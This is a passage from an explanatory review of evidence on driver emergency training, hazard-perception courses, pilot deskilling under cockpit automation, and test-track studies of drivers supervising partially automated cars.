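The instructor may also affect what drivers learn from a course. Dutch researchers evaluated a voluntary course at two sites, with track exercises meant to show how easily a car skids. According to the International Road Federation, drivers became more cautious at one site and took more risks at the other, where the instructors would rather have taught skid recovery. The instructors' attitude is a plausible cause of the difference, but Beanland and Huemmer offer another. Extreme weather at one site seemed to raise scores in the first assessment drive, perhaps because the examiners were impressed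 that new drivers could cope with it. Those higher scores would have made any later change look worse. Only 127 of the 376 people who signed up completed the study.

Austria has the most favourable national result. In 2003 it began requiring new drivers to return after their test for a drive in traffic with an instructor, a track session and a group discussion. New drivers seem to have reported fewer crashes after the change. A similar Finnish programme made little or no difference. Even if the Austrian programme caused the fall, the track session was only one part, and the drive or the discussion may have helped more.

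### Practising the emergency stop

Skid recovery and emergency braking are different skills. The steering and pedal movements that end a skid depend on how the car is sliding, and some of them feel unnatural. In a car with anti-lock brakes, an emergency stop mainly requires pressing the brake pedal hard and holding it down. After a demonstration and a little practice, drivers in the barricade study braked much harder the same day. A skill this simple may also last longer, but that is an untested guess.

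Cars have also changed since Norway's course. A Swedish research plan, *Training to Counteract Skid Accidents*, gives anti-lock brakes, anti-spin systems and four-wheel drive as reasons to rethink skid training. New cars in Europe and the United States now have electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels when the car begins to slide. Drivers therefore have less use for skid recovery than they did in the 1980s, though they need hard braking as much as before.

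Some evidence suggests that practice helps. In *Instructor's Rating of Driver's Performance during an Anti-Lock Braking Exercise on a Closed-Road Course*, drivers who had practised with anti-lock brakes, or already knew how they felt, were better at activating them than drivers who only knew what the system was. The drivers were not randomly assigned to these groups, so those with practice may have been keener drivers.

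Drivers who get better at planned stops do not necessarily respond better to a surprise. In one track experiment, drivers stopped as quickly as they could from 25 mph, and those who had read a pamphlet about anti-lock brakes stopped in 35 fewer feet on average than those who had not. (The surface must have been slippery, since a hard stop from that speed on a dry road takes only about 30 feet.) But when a block of Styrofoam suddenly entered their lane, the pamphlet made no difference.

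Studies of braking courses usually measure how well drivers stop rather than how often they crash. For example, Petersen, Barrett and Morrison (2006), in *Driver-training and emergency brake performance in cars with antilock braking systems*, tested 26 people who took a two-day course and 13 who did not, in emergency stops from 80 and 100 km/h (50 and 62 mph). Groups of this size can show whether a technique improves a stop, but they are far too small to show whether it prevents crashes. At the crash rate of the Maryland teenagers, researchers would have to follow more than 40,000 drivers in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 10 per cent reduction in crashes.

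The case against teaching emergency braking rests mostly on evidence about other skills. Such a lesson could still backfire if drivers who felt how quickly a car can stop then followed the car ahead more closely. But drivers who were shocked by how far the car travels before stopping might leave a longer gap. A trial would need to record following distance and speed in everyday driving, as well as how hard people brake.

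### Learning to see it coming

Hazard-anticipation training is meant to prevent the emergency. A learner might look at a picture of a lorry parked beside a crossing and mark where a hidden pedestrian could step out. The crash recordings suggested that drivers have more to gain from noticing trouble early than from moving their foot faster. Learners can practise spotting hazards at a computer, usually in less than an hour.

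The International Road Federation cites an experiment by McKenna, Horswill and Alexander as evidence that training people to anticipate hazards makes them take fewer risks, while training them in car control makes them take more. If so, hazard training avoids the main problem with skid courses.

Hazard perception is easy to improve in the short term. NHTSA describes a 2015 review by McDonald and colleagues of 19 studies with drivers under 21. Hazard perception improved in all 19, but none measured crashes. Most of the experiments in Beanland and Huemmer's review tested people immediately after training or about a week later, sometimes with only ten people in a group.

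The best-known crash trial tested a computer program called Risk Awareness and Perception Training (RAPT) in California. It followed over 5,000 newly licensed teenagers, according to the Transportation Research Board's *Hazard Perception and Distracted Driving Training Intervention for Teens*. In their first year of driving alone, young men who had used RAPT had 23.7 per cent fewer crashes than young men who had not. Young women who had used it had more crashes than other young women, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

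A reduction of almost a quarter would be remarkable for such a short lesson, which is a reason for caution. Analysing men and women separately gives researchers two chances to find an effect, and nothing about the training explains why it should help only men. Glad also found effects only among men, good in the dark and bad on slippery roads. Young men's driving may be easier to change, for better or worse, but two studies are not enough to establish that.

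In 1986 Denmark introduced a more structured course for learner drivers that emphasised hazard perception and defensive driving. In a survey of about 4,000 drivers, those who had taken the new course had 17 per cent fewer collisions with other vehicles in their first 18 months, and 31 per cent fewer crashes while manoeuvring, after adjustment for how much they drove. Single-vehicle crashes, which include many skids, did not change significantly. The advantage disappeared after 18 months, when both groups were crashing less. The whole curriculum had changed at once, so the hazard training may not account for all of the improvement.

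A larger trial in Washington State could give a clearer answer. Researchers from Johns Hopkins University are comparing training in hazard perception or attention to the road with vehicle maintenance lessons or the usual programme. They planned to include 8,000 people from July 2024 and to measure crash rates as well as driving behaviour, according to Syfrah, a website that reproduces the trial's registry entry. They assign the training at random by location, so local differences in roads or weather could obscure its effect if there are few locations. DecenTrialz's *Washington State Driving Intervention Research Study* lists the trial as no longer recruiting, but the researchers have not yet reported any crash results.

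## Airline pilots, and whether drivers lose skill in the same way

Drivers hardly ever use the skills they learn on a skid course, and drivers whose cars steer and brake for themselves may also stop using skills they once used every day. When people lose a skill because a machine now does the task, researchers call it deskilling. They were worrying about it in chemical plants and airliners long before ordinary cars could steer themselves.

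### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial plants. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable. But they can automate only what they understand, so operators still do the tasks that engineers couldn't automate, including taking over when the automation fails. Operators now get less practice at controlling the process but need more skill than before, because something has usually gone wrong by the time they take over.

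Bainbridge thought that both manual and mental skills would decline. To change a plant's output, an experienced operator makes a few well-judged adjustments and lets the plant settle, while a novice overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Bainbridge argued that after months of only watching, the experienced operator may control the plant like a novice and may also be unable to tell whether a swing in the output comes from a fault or from a clumsy correction of their own.

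People find it harder to recall how a process behaves if they rarely use that knowledge. They also need a picture of what the process is doing now. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build up that picture, but someone who has to take over at once must act without it.

Her remedies were a short spell of manual control in every shift or, failing that, simulator practice. She called it perhaps the final irony that the most reliable automation may need the most spending on training, because its operators so rarely have to step in.

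Bainbridge reasoned from other people's studies and did not measure how much skill operators lose, or how fast. She also suspected that the first generation of automated plants depended on the skills of operators who had learned to run plants by hand, and that later operators would not have those skills.

### Sixteen pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues looked for these losses in 16 pilots who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying, including 623 in the past year, but they had little practice without the automation. Eleven said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to keep their skills sharp, but they usually still followed the flight director, a display that shows which way to steer. Only two sometimes switched that off as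 well. None practised navigating by radio beacon, a job the flight computer had taken over.

Each pilot spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport new to most of them. They flew the arrival, the approach and the missed approach, which is the climb away from an abandoned landing. The researchers took away different parts of the automation in turn. An airline pilot in the other seat carried out routine requests but gave no advice.

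The pilots' hand-flying skills held up fairly well. The researchers counted an error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed, more than 300 feet from an assigned height, or well off course. With the autopilot off, the pilots made errors on 53 of 672 assignments, or 8 per cent. They did worst in the missed approach, the most hurried phase, where they made speed errors 14 times out of 64.

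When the pilots had to navigate without the flight computer, they made errors on 27 of 160 tasks, or 17 per cent. The tasks differ, so this comparison is rough, but the navigation errors were also more serious. Four pilots read out the height they should descend to but did not descend. Three went below the minimum height for the approach, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning it. Only one pilot completed all three phases without a mistake. The pilots still knew how to work the equipment, since 15 of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly and 15 flew to it, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Casner told the news service Inside Science that keeping track of this is "flat-out intellectual work".

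The researchers then made instruments fail, having secretly disabled the system that would have alerted the crew.

| Failure | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Strayed off course or height, or neared a stall | Diagnosed the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 75% | 81% |
| Heading indicator skewed | 94% | 63% | 38% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings false | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% |

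Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many kept following the faulty instrument. In the airspeed failure, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, a device that rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The first time, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots went on to set off the warning between four and 13 times. The cockpit had no working airspeed indicator left, so even pilots who flew by hand every day might have struggled.

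These results support Bainbridge's worry about losing thinking skills more than her worry about losing manual skills. They also agree with a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and colleagues, who trained pilots, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their ability to control the aircraft, but their memory for procedures got worse.

Casner and colleagues thought pilots might keep their mental skills if they followed what the automation was doing. About every two minutes, an experimenter asked what the pilot was thinking about. With the automation fully on, pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 20 per cent of the time, compared with 7 per cent when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). With 16 pilots, these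 correlations are suggestive at best. Daydreaming during automated flight may weaken skills, or inattentive people may fly worse anyway.

A more basic limit of the study is that nobody had tested these pilots before they began to rely on automation. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, point out that the evidence for deskilling in aviation is correlational. They cite a simulator study in which short-haul pilots, who land more often, flew better by hand than long-haul pilots. But the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and the long-haul pilots may have had less practice from the start. To prove deskilling, researchers would have to persuade one group to give up automation for a long period while a similar group kept using it, which is difficult to arrange.

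De Winter and colleagues also reproduce results from a 1958 laboratory experiment by Ammons and colleagues, in which people learned to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead. After a break of one or two years, they started out worse than when they had stopped, but they recovered within about 15 minutes. A pilot who takes over early in a descent has time to regain some of the lost skill, but a driver who has to swerve has only a few seconds.

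### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), from the BEA, France's air accident agency, reconstructs the flight from its recorders.

Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was taking a rest, so two co-pilots had to fly the aircraft by hand, at night, in turbulence. The one at the controls pulled the nose up sharply and kept it too high. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, which means that its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Counting from the moment the autopilot disconnected:

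- after 46 seconds, a stall warning began that sounded continuously for 54 seconds
- after about 90 seconds, the captain came back
- after 4 minutes and 23 seconds, the aircraft hit the sea.

Neither co-pilot ever mentioned the stall warning. The investigators attributed the first, excessive pull to startle and emotional shock, made worse because neither co-pilot had trained in flight to handle the aircraft manually at high altitude. Both had rehearsed losing their airspeed readings a few months earlier, but that exercise had none of the failure messages that filled their screen on the night. These pilots were not unusually bad, since other crews who lost their airspeed readings in cruise had also failed to carry out the manoeuvre meant for that emergency.

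The aircraft's design made recovery harder. At very low speeds, the computers rejected the readings that the stall warning depended on, so the warning stopped. When the pilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning came back. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling up again.

This crash is a poor example of pilots losing a skill through automation, though people who worry about deskilling often cite it, because the co-pilots had hardly had the chance to learn to fly by hand at high altitude. The investigators remark that, after initial training, a pilot is unlikely to approach a stall more than a few times in a career. An experienced driver gets more real practice, with perhaps one or two emergencies a year.

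### Rehearsing surprise

Airlines have always trained pilots for emergencies, from their first lessons to refresher courses throughout their careers, as Field, Boland and colleagues note in *Startle Effect Management*, a study of how training could reduce the effects of startle and surprise. But according to Inside Science, pilots can often guess from the pattern of a simulator session what will go wrong next.

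Annemarie Landman, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, told PsyPost (2018) that skills learned only in scripted scenarios can be "brittle" and fail in a real emergency. She had just studied how pilots handled a surprise stall, and one of them said he had had a different "mental image" of the task ahead. Casner's results are consistent with this. Seven pilots in his study said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training, but they handled the failures no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar faults.

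The next experiment by Landman, van Oorschot and colleagues, *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), compared two ways of practising. One group of pilots knew which control problems they would face, while the other trained in more varied scenarios and had to work out the problems as they happened. When both groups then met a surprise, those with the unpredictable training used throttle and airspeed more effectively, according to PsyPost (2018). A Delft thesis on the same question, *Using Unpredictability and Variety in Pilot Training to Improve Performance*, gives an idea of the scale, with 21 airline pilots and half an hour of flight time in each group's training.

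Results from groups of about ten can easily be misleading, but this finding makes sense. A pilot who always knows the fault in advance practises fixing it but never has to work out what it is. The braking lessons on the test track had the same weakness, because the drivers expected the alarm.

### Minutes for pilots, seconds for drivers

*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) reports a comparison of pilots and drivers by Ben Morrison, a psychologist at Macquarie University in Australia who studies how automation affects both. Pilots may have several minutes to notice a problem, find its cause and take control, while a driver has seconds. Pilots also retrain, practise in simulators and pass checks when their aircraft gets new automation, but drivers who buy a car with new systems don't have to do any of this.

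In his debate with de Winter, Abbink argues against the usual kind of Level 2 system. He adds that airlines select their pilots, who work in pairs, follow strict procedures and get help from air traffic control. His argument implies that drivers would fare worse than pilots with the same degree of automation.

Pilots do have more time than drivers to respond to an emergency, but sometimes less than it seems. The crew of Air France 447 had over four minutes before the crash, but they had taken the aircraft outside its safe limits within 46 seconds. Extra time helps only people who use it to work out what is wrong. Still, even 46 seconds is much longer than a driver usually has. A car at 45 mph travels more than half a mile in that time.

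Bainbridge, writing about industrial plants rather than cars, argued that when a failure develops within a few seconds, the response must be automatic, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot make that response reliable and a failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Operators can help only with slower failures, and they need to practise their responses often on a realistic simulator. Automatic emergency braking follows her rule for fast failures, but a Level 2 car breaks it if the driver must catch a sudden steering error.

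Drivers are better off than pilots in two respects, though. A car can often stop, which an airliner cannot do in the air, although stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous. Drivers also get far more everyday practice, even with automation. In a study for the AAA Foundation, people with Level 2 cars used the automation more than 70 per cent of the time. An average American driver who did the same would still drive by hand for up to 110 of her 370 hours a year at the wheel. Those would probably be the more instructive hours, because people in the study used the automation less when driving was more demanding. Casner's pilots kept most of their hand-flying skill with much less practice than that.

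### What Australian drivers said about their skills

*Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use* (Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026) draws on hour-long telephone interviews with 60 Australian drivers aged 19 to 78. Each driver's car had at least three driver-assistance features from a list that included reversing cameras and adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. The researchers sorted the drivers' answers into four themes: loss of driving skill, a changed sense of risk, less engagement in driving, and ways of dealing with warnings.

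Parking was the main skill that people said they had lost. One driver could not imagine parking without a rear-view camera. Another said his wife could not reverse-park properly in a loan car without one. A third had nearly hit a pole in her son's car because she forgot it had no sensors to warn her.

Some of these stories are about habit more than skill. One driver had grown so used to a blind-spot warning light that, in a car without one, they assumed the lane was clear because no light came on. This driver presumably still knows how to check over a shoulder but no longer thinks to do it. The mistake is just as dangerous as one caused by lost skill, though a reminder might correct it sooner.

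Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios's interviews are not enough to support their suggestion that a driver who relies on adaptive cruise control ultimately loses the skill to keep a safe distance. Some people said that they followed more closely or paid less attention with the system on, but nobody tested how they drove without it.

Interviews cannot measure skill, even when people answer honestly. To know that she has become worse, a driver would need to compare how well she drives now with how well she drove years ago, and she has measured neither. Someone who feels lost without a camera may still park as accurately as before, but more slowly and with less pleasure. People also overrate their ability, as the Swedish learners did after a skid lesson. In this study, some participants had barely used the features in their cars, a few of the stories were about husbands or wives, and a single researcher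 did most of the coding.

Interviews are especially unlikely to reveal a loss of emergency skills, which matter most here. People park every day, so they soon notice when it becomes difficult, but a driver whose emergency braking had become slower or weaker would not find out until she needed it. Drivers may therefore have mentioned parking so often because they could observe that loss themselves, and the fact that they didn't mention emergencies doesn't show that they have kept their emergency skills.

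De Winter and colleagues mention another interview study, in which some Tesla Autopilot users felt uncomfortable or rather scared when they went back to a car without it. They may have lost skill, or they may have come to find ordinary driving unpleasant.

### Testing drivers before and after weeks of use

A better method is to test the same people before and after they use automation regularly. Strayer, Cooper and colleagues did this for the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023). They recruited 30 drivers aged 18 to 55 who had never used vehicle automation and tested them on two stretches of motorway, with a Level 2 system both on and off. Each driver then commuted in the car for six to eight weeks, with cameras recording, and repeated the test.

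At first, the automation made driving harder. The researchers measured this with a detection task, in which people respond to a simple signal while driving and tend to respond more slowly when they are busy. After the weeks of commuting, driving with the automation had become less demanding, at least on the easier road. The researchers took this to mean that people were paying less attention to driving, but it could equally mean that people had learned to supervise the system with less effort.

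In the recordings from the commutes, the cars issued more warnings as the weeks went by, which suggests that drivers were supervising the system less strictly. Drivers also did more things unrelated to driving, but this increase did not clearly depend on whether the automation was on, so they may simply have become comfortable in the car.

In its account of the study, the foundation describes no emergency test and no measure of how well people braked or steered by hand. The study is therefore useful evidence about attention, but it doesn't show whether drivers lose the ability to respond to an emergency. Six to eight weeks is also short compared with the years people keep a car.

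An emergency test of this kind would be hard to run, because it would surprise each driver only the first time. In the barricade study, far more drivers stopped the second time, when they knew what was coming. Drivers tested before and after six months of automation would therefore probably seem to improve, even if their skill had declined.

Researchers would need two similar groups of drivers, one that had used automation for months and one that had not, and could surprise each driver only once. If half of the manual drivers avoided the obstacle but only 40 per cent of the automation users did, the researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The Ohio tests with the foam car, which were large by the standards of this field, used 245 people in all.

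### Whether drivers had much to lose

Bainbridge's argument is an odd fit for car emergencies because it assumes an expert who gets rusty. Plant operators once controlled the plant all day, and Casner's pilots had all had considerable training in flying on basic instruments. Most drivers never had comparable practice at emergency braking, and automation cannot make them forget how to brake fully if they never learned. They were already braking weakly at the surprise barricade long before Level 2 systems were common.

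This is a good argument, but its strength depends on which skill is in question. Automation could affect at least three skills: control of the vehicle, anticipation of hazards, and drivers' judgement of what they and their cars can do.

For **vehicle control**, the argument is largely right. Steering and ordinary braking are well-learned skills of hand, foot and eye, the type that pilots retained best, and most users of automation still practise them every week. Drivers seldom practise full braking, with or without automation. Drivers who take the wheel after a long absence can still be rusty in the way that Ammons and colleagues found, steering a little too much or too late. This may well pass within minutes, but an emergency could come before then.

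The argument fails for **hazard anticipation**, because drivers practise it on nearly every trip. For example, they see a ball roll into the road, expect a child, slow down and find out whether they were right. Anticipating hazards is closer to the thinking that the pilots did badly, and crash recordings suggest that it can also gain drivers the most time.

A Level 2 driver who watches the road closely still sees the ball. But if the car slows by itself, she may not need to form an expectation, and Bainbridge held that people develop this sort of knowledge only by using it and seeing whether it works. A 2019 study by Miller and Boyle, cited by Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, provides slight evidence that habits of attention can carry over. Drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after returning to manual driving.

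The analogy with pilots is also limited here because Casner's pilots had trouble with procedures, whose steps must be done in order. Spotting a hazard depends more on recognition, and people may lose that skill more slowly. Neither the interviews nor the AAA Foundation's study tested whether drivers get worse at spotting hazards after months of using automation.

Third, drivers may lose **calibrated confidence**, which now requires them to judge the car's ability as well as their own. This confidence does not depend on rehearsing emergencies, so the argument that drivers had little practice to lose does not apply, and it could change within days of buying a car. One of the Australian drivers normally kept 10 km/h below the speed limit but set the adaptive cruise control at the limit. Another switched it on when tired, expecting it to react faster than they could, and admitted making trips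 that would have been better postponed.

In the Macquarie simulator study that Downes describes, people rated their awareness of the road higher when the car drove itself, but they were slower to recognise hazards. This was the effect of a single short drive, and confidence may become more accurate with longer experience. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a study by Metz and colleagues in which people who repeatedly used a prototype Level 3 car on public roads came to understand it better without trusting it more overall.

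If the Tesla users who felt nervous in an ordinary car really had become worse at driving it, they may have been judging their own skill accurately. A nervous driver can slow down and leave a longer gap, which someone who hasn't noticed losing skill has no reason to do.

All of this concerns people who learned to drive before using automation. Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result about hand-flying depends on pilots mastering it first, and may not hold if airlines cut back that training. One of the Australian drivers similarly thought that learners should first learn to drive without the systems. A new driver who goes straight from the test to a car that does most of the motorway driving may never build up the knowledge of traffic that experienced drivers could lose. Tests of experienced drivers will not show how much new drivers learn in the first place.

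## Test-track drives in Sweden: watching the road and still crashing

Some drivers respond badly to an emergency after letting the car drive for only half an hour. That is much too short a time to forget how to steer, since drivers who lose skill to automation presumably do so over months or years. Researchers at Volvo Cars and Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg studied such failures in a series of test-track experiments published between 2018 and 2022.

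*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) describes the first three experiments, which involved a total of 106 drivers. All of them worked for Volvo Cars, but not on automation or as test drivers. Each driver sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car round a rural track at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). The XC90 kept its lane, speed and distance almost perfectly, and there was no other traffic. As in a Level 2 car, the driver had to supervise and could steer or brake at any time.

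After 30 minutes, the car in front swerved round an object in the lane, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag. The object was then about three seconds, or 60 metres, away. An observant driver could have seen it 11 to 14 seconds earlier, on a bend, before the car in front hid it again.

### Reminders, lessons and crashes

In the first experiment, 30 people received only brief instructions. The researchers told them that the car was designed to drive itself for the whole route, but that they should supervise it and keep their hands off the wheel. Eleven took their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds at a time, and one gazed at the centre of the steering wheel for almost 40 seconds. Another was asleep when the inflatable car appeared. This person pressed the accelerator when asked afterwards to press the brake.

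In this experiment the XC90 braked by itself, starting two seconds before it would have hit the inflatable car and stopping just short of it. Only six drivers steered, and only one did so before the car braked. The other 24 might still have avoided a crash without the automatic braking, since they had time left to respond when it began, and ten of them said they had felt an impulse to brake or steer.

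In the other two experiments, the car neither braked nor gave a warning. Sixteen people read a two-page manual that stressed the car's limits and the driver's responsibility. If they looked away for too long, the dashboard showed a reminder to look ahead. Halfway through the drive, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 let it. Fifteen minutes later, five of them hit the rubbish bag.

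The last 60 people had a half-hour lesson, usually between a day and two weeks before the drive. It included a video of the car failing to detect an obstacle, so the driver had to brake or steer round it. Half of this group also got a reminder whenever they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds.

| Instructions | Reminders | Object | Drivers who hit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
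| Half-hour lesson | Eyes on the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Half-hour lesson | Eyes on the road | Inflatable car | 3 of 15 |
| Half-hour lesson | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Half-hour lesson | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Inflatable car | 5 of 15 |

Altogether, 21 of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object. With a group of this size, the true share among similar drivers could plausibly be between 19 and 39 per cent.

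The reminders made people watch the road. Between 15 and 10 seconds before the object, drivers who got reminders spent 93 per cent of the time looking ahead, compared with 76 per cent in the first experiment. But crashes were about as common with the hands-on-wheel reminders (30 per cent) as without them (26 per cent), and about as common after the lesson as after the manual. The groups were too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the hands-on-wheel reminders or the lesson. Everyone in these two experiments got some instruction and some reminders, so the results do not show how many people would have crashed with neither.

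### Seeing the object and waiting for the car

Victor and colleagues blame most of the crashes on an expectation mismatch, in which the driver sees the object but expects the car to deal with it. They compare this to a ball that drops between two players because each leaves it to the other. Looking up would help an inattentive driver and practice would help one who has lost skill, but neither would help a driver who is already looking at the bag, could easily steer round it and is waiting for the car to do so.

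Waiting uses up most of the time available. At 70 km/h, a driver three seconds from the object has 58 metres left, and braking hard at 0.7 g takes about 28 metres.

- A driver who knows at once that the car will not brake has 1.6 seconds to reach the pedal.
- A driver who waits until two seconds before impact, when the XC90 braked in the first experiment, has 0.6 seconds.

Eleven of the 16 people who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. This also fits Markkula and colleagues' evidence-accumulation account, because a driver's belief that the car is about to brake would count as evidence against the driver needing to brake.

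The interviews give the most direct support. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues re-examined the same 76 drivers in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (2021). Of those who crashed, 95 per cent said they had expected the car to act, even though the researchers had told them it might not. One driver said they did not intervene "because I trusted the car". On a scale from 1 to 7, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, compared with 3.8 for those who did not crash, and no driver with low trust crashed.

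These ratings are weaker evidence than they look, because drivers gave them after the event and may well have inferred how much they trusted the car from whether they had just swerved or driven into the obstacle without braking. Behaviour recorded before the object appeared does not have this problem. In a separate analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues summarise, Tivesten and others found that drivers who later crashed had tended to look at the road less during the preceding half-hour, or to respond slowly to the reminders.

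That finding fits high trust, but it also means the experiments do not separate expectation from inattention as cleanly as the 2018 paper's title suggests. In the third experiment, six of the 16 drivers who crashed looked away at least once in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who did not crash. Some of these glances may have ended before the car in front moved aside, but drivers who look up late have less time to discover that their own car isn't braking. In the second experiment, all five drivers who crashed were looking ahead throughout the last five seconds, so looking away cannot explain their crashes.

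A person can also look straight at something and not notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. Victor and colleagues mention this possibility but consider it less likely. Pipkorn's doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022), reports that all the drivers except one visibly reacted with surprise in the videos, for example by changing expression or craning their neck. Most of those who crashed had therefore probably noticed the object, but some of them never touched the wheel and others reached for it too late.

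Lost skill is the least likely explanation for the crashes. The drivers in the second and third experiments had held a licence for about 25 years on average, and everyone had driven at least 5,000 km in the previous year. Most people avoided the object easily. Those who crashed generally started a manoeuvre too late or not at all, rather than trying one and getting it wrong.

Their expectation was also reasonable, because automatic emergency braking is meant to stop a car for a stationary vehicle, and the researchers had set this car up not to. Some of the drivers who crashed also said that this was a controlled test and that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous, much as drivers at Virginia Tech may have been willing to drive through a nylon barricade. Two of the five who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene. The 28 per cent figure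 is therefore a poor guide to how often Level 2 drivers would hit a real car.

### How quickly trust returns

The 16 drivers in the second experiment had a warning when the car drifted into the next lane, but 31 per cent of them still hit the bag a quarter of an hour later, about the same share as in the groups who had seen no fault. Either they had regained their trust in the car, or they did not connect drifting with failing to see an obstacle. The experiment had no matching group without the drift, so it cannot show whether the warning helped a little.

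Trust can recover after a failure. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), people drove a simulated Level 3 car that failed during their third drive. Their trust fell at once and then returned to its earlier level. They also watched the road more closely when the failure began, but this did not last.

Trust does not seem to keep rising with repeated use. In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, drivers' trust in a reliable Level 2 system rose slightly after each of the early drives and then levelled off. At the end of the last drive, the system failed. Two of the 22 drivers hit an obstacle. Nineteen intervened only after the car had passed a speed limit sign too fast, and eight of these came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. It is hard to know how much the earlier drives contributed, because no group experienced the failure on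 its first drive.

### The same obstacle without a crash

*It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) reports a test on the same track, with the same inflatable car and 48 other Volvo employees. Fifteen of them drove with adaptive cruise control and did the steering themselves. The other 33 rode in a car that seemed to drive itself, but a researcher in the back seat was secretly controlling it. These 33 could read or use a phone, and a take-over request came either 9 or 18 seconds before they would reach the inflatable car.

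Nobody crashed, whereas 8 of 30 drivers in the earlier experiments had hit the inflatable car. A difference this large is very unlikely to be chance, although the researchers did not assign people to the two studies at random. People who were free to read a magazine until their car told them to take over did better than people who had supervised their car for half an hour and got no warning.

The takeover request probably helped because it made clear who was driving. All but one of the 33 said they had understood that they needed to act. But a warning cannot be the whole explanation, because the drivers with adaptive cruise control also avoided the object without one. They had been steering throughout, so they had no reason to think the car would steer for them. All 15 had also noticed the object before the car in front moved aside, compared with only 6 of the 17 who got the later request.

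This suggests that steering keeps a driver involved in a way that resting the hands on the wheel does not. But with only 15 drivers, zero crashes is still compatible with a true crash rate of up to about 18 per cent.

### Aftereffects in a road-work zone

Automation may also affect how people drive after they take back control. Researchers use the term "automation aftereffects" for slower responses, poorer control and rougher manoeuvres after automated driving. Studies had found these effects in simulators, and *Automation Aftereffects* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2022) tested for them on a track.

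Seventeen drivers had to steer through a mock road-work zone made of 12 cones. They did this once for practice and once more in manual driving, and then after 4.5 minutes and after 14 minutes of automation. About half had the longer automated stretch first. During the automated stretches, they played a game on a tablet. The car signalled them to take over when they were 9 to 11 seconds from the first cone. Five to seven seconds after that signal, the car in front moved aside and revealed the cones.

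| Average | Manual driving | After 4.5 minutes of automation | After 14 minutes of automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of steering, before the first cone | 3.0 s | 3.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Highest speed | 40 mph | 42 mph | 42 mph |
| Highest sideways acceleration | 0.13 g | 0.15 g | 0.16 g |

Nobody hit a cone. After automation, drivers began to steer slightly earlier than in manual driving, but they also drove a little faster and cornered a little harder. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that the car slowed while drivers were finding the accelerator, and they then had to catch up with the car in front. Even the highest average lateral acceleration was far below the roughly 0.4 g that marks an evasive swerve.

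The clearest effect of the longer spell was that four drivers failed to switch off the automation on their first attempt because they released the buttons too soon. No one had this trouble after 4.5 minutes. This is a difficulty with the controls, and a simpler button might remove it.

The design somewhat favoured automation. Every driver did the manual run before either automated run, so they knew the cones better when they reached them after automation. That alone could explain why they steered earlier. A familiar row of cones at 40 mph is also a much easier test than an unexpected obstacle.

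In her thesis, Pipkorn concludes that her experiments could not confirm the severe aftereffects found in simulators. That conclusion is fair, but it does not prove that such effects don't exist. Her track experiments gave drivers time budgets of at least nine seconds, while many simulator studies give them seven or fewer. She accepts that some time budgets will always be too short.

### What the simulators found

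In a 2013 simulator experiment by Gold and colleagues, the car alerted drivers to take control five or seven seconds before an obstacle. They began to steer 0.9 to 1.5 seconds later than people who had been driving manually, and accelerated, braked and swerved two to three times as hard. In a 2015 simulator study by Louw and colleagues, distracted drivers reached 1.7 times the sideways acceleration of manual drivers. On the track, the ratios were about 1.2 to 1.3. The ratios come from different measures, so they can be compared only roughly.

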